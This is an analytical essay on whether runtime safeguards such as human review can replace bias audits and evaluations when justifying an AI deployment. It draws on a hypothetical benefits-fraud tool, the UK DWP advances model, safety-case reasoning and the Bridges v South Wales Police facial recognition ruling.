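# Process assurance and runtime safeguards in arguing that an AI deployment is safe

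## Inquiry, safeguards and the two meanings of "process"

Assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system is safe enough to use. An organisation that wants to deploy an AI system, such as a company releasing a chatbot or a public agency sorting benefit claims, can investigate the system by running tests, looking for bias in the outputs and recording whom it might harm. It can also add a safeguard to catch harm while the system runs, such as a staff member who reviews each output. Most organisations do some of both. The hard question is whether and when such a safeguard can excuse an organisation from investigating. Administrative lawyers, safety engineers and AI companies have each had to answer some version of this question.

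Inquiry means finding out, before or during deployment, what a system does and whom it may harm. Its usual forms are evaluations (tests of what a system can do or tends to do), bias audits (comparisons of how it treats different groups of people) and impact assessments (written studies of who stands to lose from it). A runtime safeguard is a measure that acts while the system is in use to stop or reduce harm, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs or a monitor that raises an alarm when it detects trouble. A human check is a safeguard that requires a person to confirm an output before anyone may act on it. An agency can audit a tool that has been in use for years, so timing does not distinguish inquiry from safeguards.

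### A fraud tool and a caseworker

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a tool that scores claims and flags those that look fraudulent. A caseworker reads each flagged file, may phone the claimant, and then confirms or clears the flag. Payment stops only if the caseworker confirms the flag. The agency has 80,000 honest claimants in group A and 20,000 in group B; the groups could be nationalities or age bands. In a year, the tool flags 1% of the honest claimants in group A and 4% of those in group B. These percentages are false positive rates, meaning the share of honest claimants whom the tool wrongly flags.

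The tool wrongly flags 1% of the 80,000 honest claimants in one group and 4% of the 20,000 in the other, which is 800 people from each, so caseworkers see no imbalance. The fourfold gap appears only when someone divides by the number of honest claimants in each group, and caseworkers never see almost all of those people. A bias auditor can estimate the two rates by drawing a sample from all claims, flagged or not, and establishing which are honest. From the same sample, the auditor can count the frauds that the tool missed, which caseworkers don't see either. The agency can learn most of this before the tool affects any real payments.

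An audit produces figures, though, and doesn't correct mistakes in individual claims. A caseworker can notice that a claimant was flagged for having two addresses because they moved house last week, ask for a document the tool never had, and stop the mistake before the claimant loses a payment. The caseworker can also deal with a claim unlike any in the auditor's sample.

Suppose the caseworkers clear 95% of the wrong flags in both groups. Forty honest people in each group still lose a payment, which is 1 in 2,000 in group A and 1 in 500 in group B. The rate in group B is still four times the rate in group A, because a safeguard that works equally well for everyone reduces both rates by the same factor. The other 1,520 honest people who were flagged are cleared, but they have to wait while somebody reads their files.

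### The British counterpart

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a system close to this. A machine-learning model scores requests for advances, which tide people over until their first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The model sends high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. In *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, DWP calls that human decision its "ultimate safeguard".

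The department's analysts also found disparities that no employee could have found by reading files. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Employees then declined about the same proportion of referrals in both groups (a ratio of 0.97, statistically indistinguishable from 1). If employees approve the same share of referrals in each group, needless referrals also fall on non-UK applicants about 2.27 times as often, so equal accuracy per referral does not mean an equal burden per applicant. The disparities were larger for applicants aged 55 to 65. The model referred them 2.80 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and the referrals proved correct only 0.58 times as often. The delay to a legitimate applicant was small, with a median of one day. The department saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination, kept the model running and promised to retrain it.

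The assessment covered only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. The analysts wanted equality data for at least 70% of the people the model referred, but too few had answered the department's optional questions. The 2025 assessment could therefore cite the human check but no measurement for race or disability. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis had found statistically significant disparities related to disability, marital status, age and nationality.

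The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked into the model and took no further action. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepted, based on data it could not publish, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That settles whether nationality is an input, but a model without that input can still refer foreign nationals twice as often if other details of their claims resemble those of past frauds.

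IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is now testing another model, which picks Universal Credit claims for review. The department again says that staff will make all the decisions. A month earlier, it had denied using AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" in a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The word "directly" presumably means that the denial doesn't cover models that send a case to an ordinary employee first.

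### What the developer did and what the system is like

Comparing the audit with the caseworker relies on a distinction between inquiry, which means learning about a risk, and safeguards, which block it. People often confuse this with the distinction between what the developer did and what the system is like, which engineers describe in terms of process evidence and product evidence. Process evidence concerns how people built, tested and managed a system, and who those people were. Product evidence, such as test results and analysis of the system's behaviour, concerns the system itself.

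Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, contrast confidence in the rigour of a process with confidence in how the software behaves. Whole arguments can lean towards one or the other. For example, Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2024), in *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument*, contrast an argument from how a design controls risk with an argument from compliance with a published standard. Engineers have long disagreed about how much weight each deserves.

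The two distinctions cut across each other. Five familiar measures fall into the grid like this:

| | What the developer did | What the system is like |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about a risk | Staff competence record | Evaluation; bias audit |
| Blocking the harm | (none) | Output filter; human check |

An evaluation and a bias audit both show how the system behaves. A staff competence record, such as a file showing that the auditors were trained in statistics, describes people and bears on the risk only indirectly. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, call such material "backing" evidence. It gives a reason to trust direct evidence such as test results, and they expect a developer will normally need both.

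The filter and the caseworker are on the right because both are parts of the system in operation. Counting the caseworker as part of the system is a broad view, but Weaver and colleagues take a similarly broad one when they treat safety as a property of the complete system in its context. The empty cell is empty because a developer's past work can stop a wrong decision today only through something it left in the running system, and that thing is then the safeguard.

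An agency that relies on its caseworkers as a safeguard still needs evidence that they catch errors. This can be product evidence, from a trial that measures how many wrong flags the caseworkers clear, or process evidence, from a record of their training. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, lists required training as "N/A", perhaps because employees never learn which cases came from the model.

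### Why an evaluation is "process" to a lawyer

"Process" has a different meaning in law. A process duty concerns how a public body reaches a decision, whereas an outcome duty concerns the result. A public body can breach a process duty even if the result harms nobody. The public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to equality in their work, is a process duty.

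A lawyer and an engineer would classify the invented agency's bias audit differently. The lawyer wants to know whether the agency did the audit before deciding to deploy the tool, and whether the officials who decided properly considered the findings, so the lawyer treats the audit as part of the decision process. The engineer looks at the 1% and the 4%, which are facts about the tool, and treats the audit as product evidence. Neither is wrong, but they can easily mislead each other. An engineer who calls process evidence weak means that good working habits do not guarantee good software. A lawyer who hears this might conclude that audits matter less than people thought, which is nearly the opposite of what the engineer meant.

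Even engineers need some care in distinguishing process from product, because testing is an activity as well as a source of results. Habli and colleagues treat test results as outputs of a process, and accept that a rigorous process gives grounds for trusting them. One example of a process statement in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is that a developer tested its system with state-of-the-art techniques. The finding that the tool flags 4% of honest people in group B could come from the same test, but it is a statement about the product.

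### A three-line safety case

Engineers assemble such evidence into a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used them, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites the definition in a British defence standard in its own work on AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three parts. A claim is a statement, true or false, about some property of a thing. Evidence is material that establishes facts. The argument is the rule that gets a reader from the evidence to the claim. For the benefits agency, a very small safety case might run:

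- Claim: in this agency's use, the tool and its caseworkers wrongly stop payments to fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest claimants a year.
- Argument: an honest claimant loses a payment only if the tool flags the claim and a caseworker then confirms the flag, so the rate of wrong stops is the share of honest claimants whom the tool flags, times the share of those flags that caseworkers confirm.
- Evidence: a test in which the tool flagged 1.6% of honest claimants, and a trial in which caseworkers confirmed 5% of the wrong flags.

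Multiplying gives 0.08%, or 8 in 10,000, which is below the claim's limit of 10 in 10,000. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, so the burden of proof lies with the agency. A reviewer will therefore look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the case. The agency must answer these before the conclusion stands. For example, the caseworkers in the trial may have known that someone was watching and taken more care than usual.

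The wording of the claim needs the same scrutiny, because it covers honest claimants taken together. In group B the rate is 4% times 5%, or 0.2%, which is twice the limit. If the agency had promised fewer than 1 in 1,000 in every group, the case would fail, and the agency would need the bias audit to find that out.

### Measures that do both jobs

Some measures both block harm and produce evidence. A monitor that cuts off dangerous chatbot conversations is a safeguard, and the company also learns from its log what users attempt. DWP's human check works similarly. The department sends employees high-risk requests along with a random sample of requests the model scored as low-risk, to track the fraud the model misses. Employees cannot see the score or that the model made the referral. The department's analysts combine these low-risk cases with a random sample of high-risk ones and compare the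 model's referrals with the combined sample. Against that baseline, DWP calculates that the model is 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent requests. Without the low-risk cases, the check would produce evidence only about people the model had already picked out.

DWP told MPs in a December 2025 letter that over three years employees had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model identified as high-risk, which directly saved less than £5.0m. The scale of the model's use is withheld from the transparency record, so outsiders will struggle to compare those 7,000 rejections with the number of referrals that employees approved.

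An audit that relies on a human check inherits that check's faults. The fairness assessment counts a referral as correct when the employee declined the request. If employees were harder on foreign applicants than on British ones, some of the model's needless referrals of foreign applicants would count as correct, and the reassuring 0.97 would partly reflect the employees' bias. Hiding the score guards against employees deferring to the model, but not against prejudice they already had.

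## The argument that safeguards can replace inquiry, premise by premise

Suppose the invented benefits agency skips its bias audit and points to its caseworkers instead. The careful version of its reasoning has six premises:

1. What matters is whether harm occurs.
2. The agency knows the relevant harms well enough to guard against them.
3. The safeguard covers every case in which those harms could occur.
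4. Somebody has shown that the safeguard works on this system.
5. The safeguard does not fail in the same cases as the system.
6. The agency owes nobody an inquiry for its own sake.

Therefore the agency may skip the inquiry.

Anyone who accepts all six premises will find the conclusion hard to reject. Premises 1 and 6 are about values, but premises 2 to 5 are factual claims that someone has to check. This weakens the conclusion, because the agency may at most replace one inquiry with another. The argument still has force, since testing caseworkers may be cheaper than auditing a tool.

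### Whether only harm matters

Premise 1 has respectable support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* says the goal of AI risk management is to prevent harm in practice. On this view, an inquiry is valuable only to the extent that it prevents harm.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person should always gather free evidence before deciding. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that this may be false, and that gathering evidence is rational only when it makes your act depend on what you find. By that rule, an agency that would deploy its tool whatever the audit found has no reason to audit. Bradley and Steele add in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, who probably include most officials asked how likely their tool is to be biased.

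A safeguard lowers the value of an audit. Suppose an audit would lead the invented agency's engineers to cut the false positive rate in group B from 4% to 1%, reducing wrong flags in that group from 800 a year to 200. If flags stopped payments automatically, the audit would save 600 people a year from losing a payment. If caseworkers cleared 95% of wrong flags first, it would save 30. By this measure, the caseworkers make the audit one-twentieth as valuable, and the agency could reasonably decline it if it were expensive enough. But the agency can only calculate this if it already knows that the false positive rate in group B is 4%.

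The sum also leaves out the people whom caseworkers clear after a delay. Caseworkers can't prevent the harm from that delay, because their own review causes it. A defender of the argument can reply that delay and unequal burdens are harms like any other. That reply preserves premise 1, but the safeguard then has to cover more harms.

### Knowing what to guard against

People design safeguards with particular harms in mind, and can miss others. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives two examples in his Regulatory Review article *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. American regulators first tested air bags with crash dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed the test turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. Regulators also required child-resistant medicine containers, but adults struggled to open them and many left them open, which increased the risk of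 poisoning children.

Food regulators have made the search for hazards a compulsory first step. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes rules called Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which require a food company to list what could go wrong at every stage of production and then choose the points at which to control it. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the reason was an incomplete hazard analysis. The sample was under 1% of the plants the department inspected, so the rate elsewhere may have been different.

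Sceptics of inquiry before deployment answer that some harms cannot be known until people use a system. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in a report quoted in HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* that "some harm is inevitable as society learns" about new applications. She is probably right, but the same objection applies equally to a filter designed in advance. Harms that only appear in use are a reason to keep monitoring the system, which is also a form of inquiry.

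### Coverage, performance and shared blind spots

A safeguard can be applied to every case and still miss the harm. American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting microbes. Caseworkers are just as badly placed to notice differences between groups.

The natural reply is to add a second safeguard that reviews totals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who step in on exceptions and people who review aggregate performance, and recommends layering them according to the stakes. It lists as a drawback of aggregate review that it "sees individual harm late". In the agency's case, the reply also undermines the claim that safeguards can replace inquiry, because comparing totals across groups is a bias audit.

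Organisations often take premise 4, that the safeguard works, for granted. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that they assume people can oversee algorithms, though most research suggests people cannot. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to imply safety without examining what the human achieves. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recount a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software could not work out what she was. The person responsible for taking over was allegedly watching television on her phone.

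A defender can reasonably suggest that the agency measure how well its reviewers do, but that measurement is itself an inquiry. *READY or Not* (2026) treats the reviewers' success rate as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for tests of whether reviewers have the time, expertise and authority to disagree. The results would also apply only to the system tested. Caseworkers who clear 95% of one tool's wrong flags may clear a smaller share after an update if the new version's mistakes look more plausible.

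The worry behind premise 5 is that even a good reviewer may share the system's blind spots. Suppose the tool flags people with two addresses because past investigators found such people suspicious. Caseworkers trained by those investigators may well agree with the tool, and multiplying the tool's average error rate by the caseworkers' would then understate the risk that both are wrong.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers can judge independently of a model's score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions in which reviewers' decisions did not systematically depend on which of two model scores they saw. The paper warns against treating this as an endorsement of human review. The warning is sound, because a reviewer who ignores a score may still catch none of its mistakes.

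The agency can check for shared blind spots by testing caseworkers on the tool's actual wrong flags instead of on training files. This requires establishing which flags were wrong, which is much of the work of an audit.

### Whether the agency owes anyone an inquiry

No measurement can settle premise 6. The Court of Appeal rejected it for British public bodies in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), a case about facial recognition, but the moral question extends beyond British law. A claimant in group B might think the agency owed her an effort to find out whether its tool treats people like her worse, even if a caseworker cleared her the same day. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises writing on human oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses a system rather than the person or group affected.

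A defender will reply that we want such duties only because inquiry tends to prevent harm, so nobody has a complaint if inquiry would have prevented nothing. This seems right for a company that recommends films. It is less convincing for an agency that can stop someone's income, because claimants can't go to another agency and have to rely on officials to take their interests seriously.

Inquiries also produce records that outsiders can use. Selbst, a legal scholar, notes that impact assessments create documentation for later accountability and future policy, although companies' incentives can undermine the assessments. A claimant who suspects discrimination will struggle to prove it if the agency kept no records.

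### Four thought experiments

Imagine that the agency's tool flags 1% of honest claimants in both groups, but nobody has ever checked. No claimant is worse off than under an audited tool with the same rates, so if only harm matters, the missing audit did them no harm. But the officials would have acted the same way if the rates had been 1% and 4%. Their tool is fair by luck, and they can't cite its fairness in their defence because they don't know about it. A policy of never checking must also be judged by the unfair tools it lets through.

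The argument is stronger if the filter never fails. Suppose a chatbot company has a filter that blocks every reply containing instructions for making a poison. Further tests of whether the chatbot can produce such instructions would not affect that harm, so the company can skip them. But the company still doesn't know whether the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, or what else the filter blocks. A filter that stopped every reply mentioning poison would also never let the instructions through, but it would keep a nurse from getting the name of an antidote. In practice, the company would also have to attack the filter in many ways before it had grounds to believe that it never fails.

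Now suppose the agency protects claimants' privacy by never recording nationality and by deleting every cleared flag overnight. This is a real safeguard, since a leak would expose less and a prejudiced caseworker would have less information to act on. But an auditor can no longer count the wrong flags or compare them by nationality. Coglianese and Crum have a similar worry about banning racial variables from AI systems. A model can still learn to discriminate by using zip codes (American postcodes), and the ban may prevent developers from noticing. The agency also loses its evidence about the caseworkers, because the cleared flags recorded the mistakes the caseworkers caught. It could keep a small sample of records under tight access controls, though this would give claimants somewhat less privacy. Otherwise it has to accept premises 4 and 5 without checking them.

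Finally, if the agency keeps the audit but removes the caseworkers, payments stop automatically. The agency knows both false positive rates precisely, but this knowledge prevents no harm unless somebody acts on it. All 1,600 honest people whom the tool flags lose a payment, compared with 80 when caseworkers read the files.

People sometimes act without being forced to. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that requires companies to study how they could use less of certain toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The law relies on companies finding changes that also pay for themselves. The benefits agency has a weaker incentive to act, because every payment it wrongly stops saves it money, at least until the claimant appeals.

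### Regulating results, equipment or planning

Regulators also have to decide whether to judge organisations by their results. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish three types of rule. A technology-based rule specifies equipment or steps, such as a particular pollution control. A performance-based rule specifies a result, such as a limit on emissions, and leaves the method to the company. In legal terms, this creates an outcome duty. A management-based rule creates a process duty, because it requires the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them, as HACCP does.

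The general argument for judging companies by results is that they usually know more than the regulator about how to achieve them. A company that can choose its own method can pick the cheapest one or invent a better one, and the regulator doesn't need to understand every factory. Premise 1 is appealing for the same reason, which here applies to a whole industry.

It works only if the regulator can measure the results. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Companies sometimes have to ship meat before the laboratory results come back, and in chemical safety the result to avoid is a rare disaster. Coglianese and Lazer therefore match the type of rule to two conditions, the cost of measuring results and how alike the companies are:

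| | Companies are alike and technology is stable | Companies differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator can measure results cheaply | Technology-based or performance-based | Performance-based |
| Regulator cannot measure results cheaply | Technology-based | Management-based |

In the bottom right cell, the regulator can neither measure the harm nor prescribe one solution for everyone. It will also find it hard to check a company's claim that its safeguard works, so it has good reason to ask how the company established this.

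Management-based rules have a mixed record. After HACCP began, the prevalence of *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat, though the comparison doesn't control for other causes. Three years into the equivalent programme for seafood, most fish processors' plans still broke the rules. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may make only a token effort unless somebody checks both the plan and how the company carries it out.

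A regulator shouldn't just order companies to fix whatever problems they find. Suppose a company thinks a study has a 10% chance of revealing a $1 million saving and a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix. The expected gain is $100,000 and the expected cost is $200,000, so the company is better off not doing the study. A duty to add safeguards against known risks, with no duty to investigate, therefore gives companies a reason not to look for risks.

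*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs management-based rules because its uses are too varied for a regulator to list. In its example, a restaurant uses a model to take orders, and mistakes are fairly harmless until the restaurant lets the same model answer questions about life-threatening allergies. Suing is another way of judging by results, but it comes too late to protect the victim, who may also struggle to prove what caused the injury.

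They would keep performance standards for narrow uses with measurable results. An AI-assisted braking system, for instance, can be tested in the same way as any other brakes. The benefits agency's tool is arguably narrow enough for such a standard, but if a regulator set a limit on wrongly stopped payments within each group, it would need the bias audit to enforce that limit.

For AI with many uses, Coglianese and Crum propose that companies identify possible failures in advance, have people attack the system to find weaknesses, keep monitoring it in use and let outsiders audit their plans. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the Arizona test programme might have asked for more testing at night, which could have prevented the crash.

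## Bridges v South Wales Police: a human check and the duty to look for bias

South Wales Police made much the same argument as the invented benefits agency and lost. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never tried to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Officers checked every match before anyone acted on it, but the court held that this did not make up for the failure to look for bias.

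The claimant, Edward Bridges, is a civil liberties campaigner who lived in Cardiff. He said police cameras had captured his face twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The force could not check whether its software had processed his face, presumably because it had deleted the data, but it accepted his account.

### What the cameras and the officers did

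Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. Software turns each face into measurements, compares them with those of the faces on the list and calculates a similarity score. If the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alert. A low threshold produces more false alerts, and a high one misses more people on the list. The manufacturer generally suggests a value, but most systems let the user change it.

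South Wales Police used NeoFace Watch, software made by the Japanese company NEC, about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. The watchlists held 400 to 800 people. The software may have scanned around 500,000 faces, and the overwhelming majority belonged to people of no interest to the police.

When the software raised an alert, a police officer compared the two images. If the officer disagreed with the match, nothing more happened. If the officer agreed, colleagues nearby could approach and question the person, and in some cases search or arrest them. At least two people therefore had to act on an alert before it could lead to a stop.

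This human check probably missed at least one error on the day in the shopping street. The software raised ten alerts, two of them false. The judges noted that officers did not intervene in one of those two cases, which implies that they did in the other.

### What the equality duty required

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty grew out of the public inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. The inquiry reported in 1999 and found institutional racism. Until then, race equality law had mainly penalised people who were proven to have discriminated. Parliament responded in 2000 by requiring public authorities to examine their own practices without waiting for someone to prove discrimination.

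Bridges claimed that the force had never had due regard to the possibility that the software discriminated. He did not claim that the software actually did so. The force had written only one equality impact assessment, in April 2017. Bridges's lawyers argued that it considered only direct discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of race or sex, and ignored indirect discrimination, where a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Software that misidentified women more often than men could discriminate indirectly. By the appeal hearing, his lawyers focused on the force's failure to investigate this risk in the years after the assessment.

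Earlier cases had established that an authority must fulfil the equality duty before and while it considers a policy, and that the duty continues afterwards. The authority must fulfil the duty in substance, not by ticking boxes, and can't delegate it. It must also acquire any relevant information it lacks. Once it properly understands the likely effect on equality, it can decide for itself how much weight to give that effect.

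### The failsafe argument

The Divisional Court, which heard the case first, had sided with the police in 2019 and saw "an air of unreality" in the equality claim. Bridges's expert witness, the computer scientist Anil Jain, had explained that facial recognition systems are often biased, but without access to NEC's data, he could not say whether this one was. The court concluded that the force had no specific reason to suspect its software of bias.

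The court suggested that the force might now wish to consider investigating further, but that in deciding it should take account of the human check, which the court called "an important failsafe". Officers took no step against anyone unless one of them had personally judged the match to be right. The court also noted that Jain had not said whether such a check could deal with any bias. This left the claimant to show that the safeguard was inadequate, whereas in a safety case the organisation has to show that its safeguard works.

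The Court of Appeal gave three reasons for rejecting the argument.

First, the equality duty is a process duty, and the human check affects only what happens to people after the decision, so the check was "not material" to whether the force had complied. According to the judges, good processes matter because they tend to produce better decisions and because they make authorities accountable whatever the outcome. The judges said this duty also helps to reassure people of every race and sex that officials have considered their interests. Accountability and reassurance are valuable even when the decision turns out to be harmless. This answers the defender in the previous section who said that we want such duties only because they prevent harm.

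The second reason was that people make mistakes too, especially when they identify faces. English judges have to warn juries about this in criminal trials, particularly where a witness had never seen the person before. An officer comparing photographs of two strangers is in a similar position. The officer's task is also difficult because the software passes on only pairs that look alike.

The judges' third reason was that the check did not address the complaint that the force had not informed itself about possible bias. Like the benefits agency's caseworkers, an officer who rejects a false match protects one person but doesn't learn the error rate for each group.

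The reason about human error is the easiest to overcome, because a force could run a trial showing that its officers catch nearly every false match. The other two reasons would still apply if the officers caught every one, so the ruling doesn't depend on how good the human check is. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) say that, as a matter of logic, a decision to use a failsafe cannot satisfy an earlier obligation to gather information.

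The human check can still matter once a force has measured a bias. An authority that understands an effect decides how much weight to give it, so the force could presumably conclude that its officers would correct enough of the errors. It is less clear whether a well-tested check could reduce the amount of inquiry the law requires. The judges said that the duty depends on context, which arguably includes a good check, but they did not pursue the point.

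The Home Secretary's code of practice for surveillance cameras, to which police forces must have regard, already called for both measures. Under the code, facial recognition should be "suitably validated" and a person should always intervene before a decision is made that affects someone adversely.

### Why 290 alerts could not show whether the software was fair

The force also relied on statistics. A police constable, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed the alerts from deployments between the Champions League final of 2017 and June 2018, and said that he had seen no bias. His figures by sex were:

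| | Alerts | True | False | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| Total | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

A false positive rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who walked past and were not on the watchlist, which is different from the figure in the last column. Nearly all of those people set off no alert, and the constable acknowledged that he did not know who they were.

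To see why this matters, we can invent three crowds and divide the real numbers of false alerts, 124 for men and 84 for women, by the numbers of men and women in each:

| Invented crowd | Men not on the list | Women not on the list | False positive rate, men | False positive rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 124,000 | 84,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mostly men | 248,000 | 42,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
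| Mostly women | 62,000 | 168,000 | 0.2% | 0.05% |

The constable's figures fit all three. If the crowd was mixed, the software wrongly flagged men and women equally often. If it was mostly men, as at many sporting events, the software wrongly flagged women four times as often as men, and if it was mostly women, the reverse.

For the same reason, the gap between 66% and 82% doesn't prove bias against women. If the police were looking for few women, there would be few true alerts for women. False alerts would then make up a larger share of women's alerts than of men's, even if the software were equally accurate for both sexes.

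The force had another explanation for the gap. Many of the false alerts for women involved two women on the watchlists whose features were so generic that the software matched them with many other people. The manufacturer calls such a person a "lamb". This may well explain the high number, but the software still misidentified the other women. If lambs are more common among women than men, they are one way the software could be biased.

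The figures on race were even less informative. The constable classed 98% of the people behind true alerts and 98.5% of those behind false alerts as "white north European". That leaves about three false alerts involving people from other ethnic groups, which is too few for a reliable comparison, and nobody knew how many people from those groups had walked past the cameras.

The Court of Appeal held that these statistics did not answer the complaint. It added that the constable lacked the expertise to deal with the technical side of the software. Maxwell and Tomlinson point out that the judges examined both what information the force needed and who was competent to assess it.

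### How a privacy safeguard blocked the inquiry

The force could not supply the missing numbers because its system immediately deleted the image and measurements of any face that matched nobody on the watchlist, and no officer saw them. The judges accepted that this made it impossible to know the race and sex of everyone the software had scanned.

The judges also approved of the deletion. In the privacy part of the judgment, they called it "crucial" and hoped that the police would make it a clear requirement instead of just describing it in a policy document. Deletion therefore helped protect the public's privacy but also stopped the force from checking its live results for bias. The invented agency that deletes cleared flags overnight has a similar problem, although the records that South Wales Police lost were those of people who were never flagged.

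The judges did not accept the deletion as an excuse. They said the software might still have an inbuilt bias, and that this "needs to be tested". The force had other ways to investigate. For instance, it kept ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days, so somebody could have used it to count a sample of passers-by, grouped by apparent sex and race. The count would have been rough, and the constable did his analysis in about November 2018, long after the footage he needed would have been deleted.

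A controlled test avoids the difficulty. Testers recruit volunteers of known sex and ethnicity, have them walk past the cameras, and count how often the software mistakes them for someone else. The testers know how many people from each group walked past because they chose the volunteers, and nobody has to keep data about strangers.

South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software. In its 2023 report, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false positives by race or sex at a similarity threshold of 0.6. This is weaker than proof that there is no difference, especially when false alerts are rare. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched Black people more often than others. The tests therefore showed the police which settings to avoid, which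 an officer comparing pairs of photographs would have been very unlikely to discover.

### The manufacturer's assurances

The force's remaining evidence came from Paul Roberts, a senior employee of an NEC subsidiary. He said that NEC had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnicities, but that further details were commercially sensitive. Jain replied that nobody could rule out bias without thoroughly evaluating the training data.

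The Court of Appeal did not decide which of them was right. It accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but held that the secrecy did not enable the force to meet its duty, which it could not delegate. The force had never satisfied itself, directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. It had obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit.

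An engineer would class both what Roberts offered and the training data Jain wanted to see as process evidence. The laboratory's test produced product evidence, and such a test doesn't require the manufacturer to reveal its training data. A public body can therefore still comply when a manufacturer keeps that data secret, as long as the manufacturer lets the body test the product.

### The safeguards in the privacy claim

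Bridges also relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Police may interfere with that right only in accordance with the law and only if the interference is proportionate, meaning roughly that it fairly balances the interests of the individual and the community.

He won on the requirement of law, because the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The watchlist could include "persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police. This excessive discretion also undermined the force's data protection impact assessment, which had assumed that using the cameras complied with Article 8.

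Bridges lost on proportionality, which the Court of Appeal considered although it no longer needed to. The human check played no part in the court's reasoning. The software had never matched Bridges with anybody, so no officer had any reason to look at his photograph. The deletion of his data mattered more to the court. The lower court had described the interference as the near-instant processing and discarding of that data, and the Court of Appeal agreed that the effect on him was negligible.

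Bridges's lawyers argued that the court should also count the effect on everyone else who walked past. The judges replied that the claim was about Bridges on two days, and that in any case a very slight impact does not become weightier because many people share it. That reasoning would be useless for detecting bias. The human check would presumably matter more in a proportionality claim by someone the software had wrongly matched, because it determines whether the police stop that person.

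### How far the ruling goes

The judges did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges had not asked them to. *Public Sector Equality Duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), which the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit published four months after the judgment, stresses this. It concludes that public bodies probably have to take reasonable steps to detect bias in their algorithms, and reports "increasing consensus" that the duty obliges them to test. A duty to test goes slightly further than the judgment, although it is hard to see what else would have satisfied the judges in this case.

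The duty requires an authority to take reasonable steps to find out what it does not yet know about the likely effect of its policy on different groups. The judges said that it "does not require the impossible". Courts usually let an authority decide how far to look into the facts, as long as its choice is not unreasonable. Here, however, the judges asked whether the force had done all that it reasonably could, which Maxwell and Tomlinson consider arguably a more demanding test.

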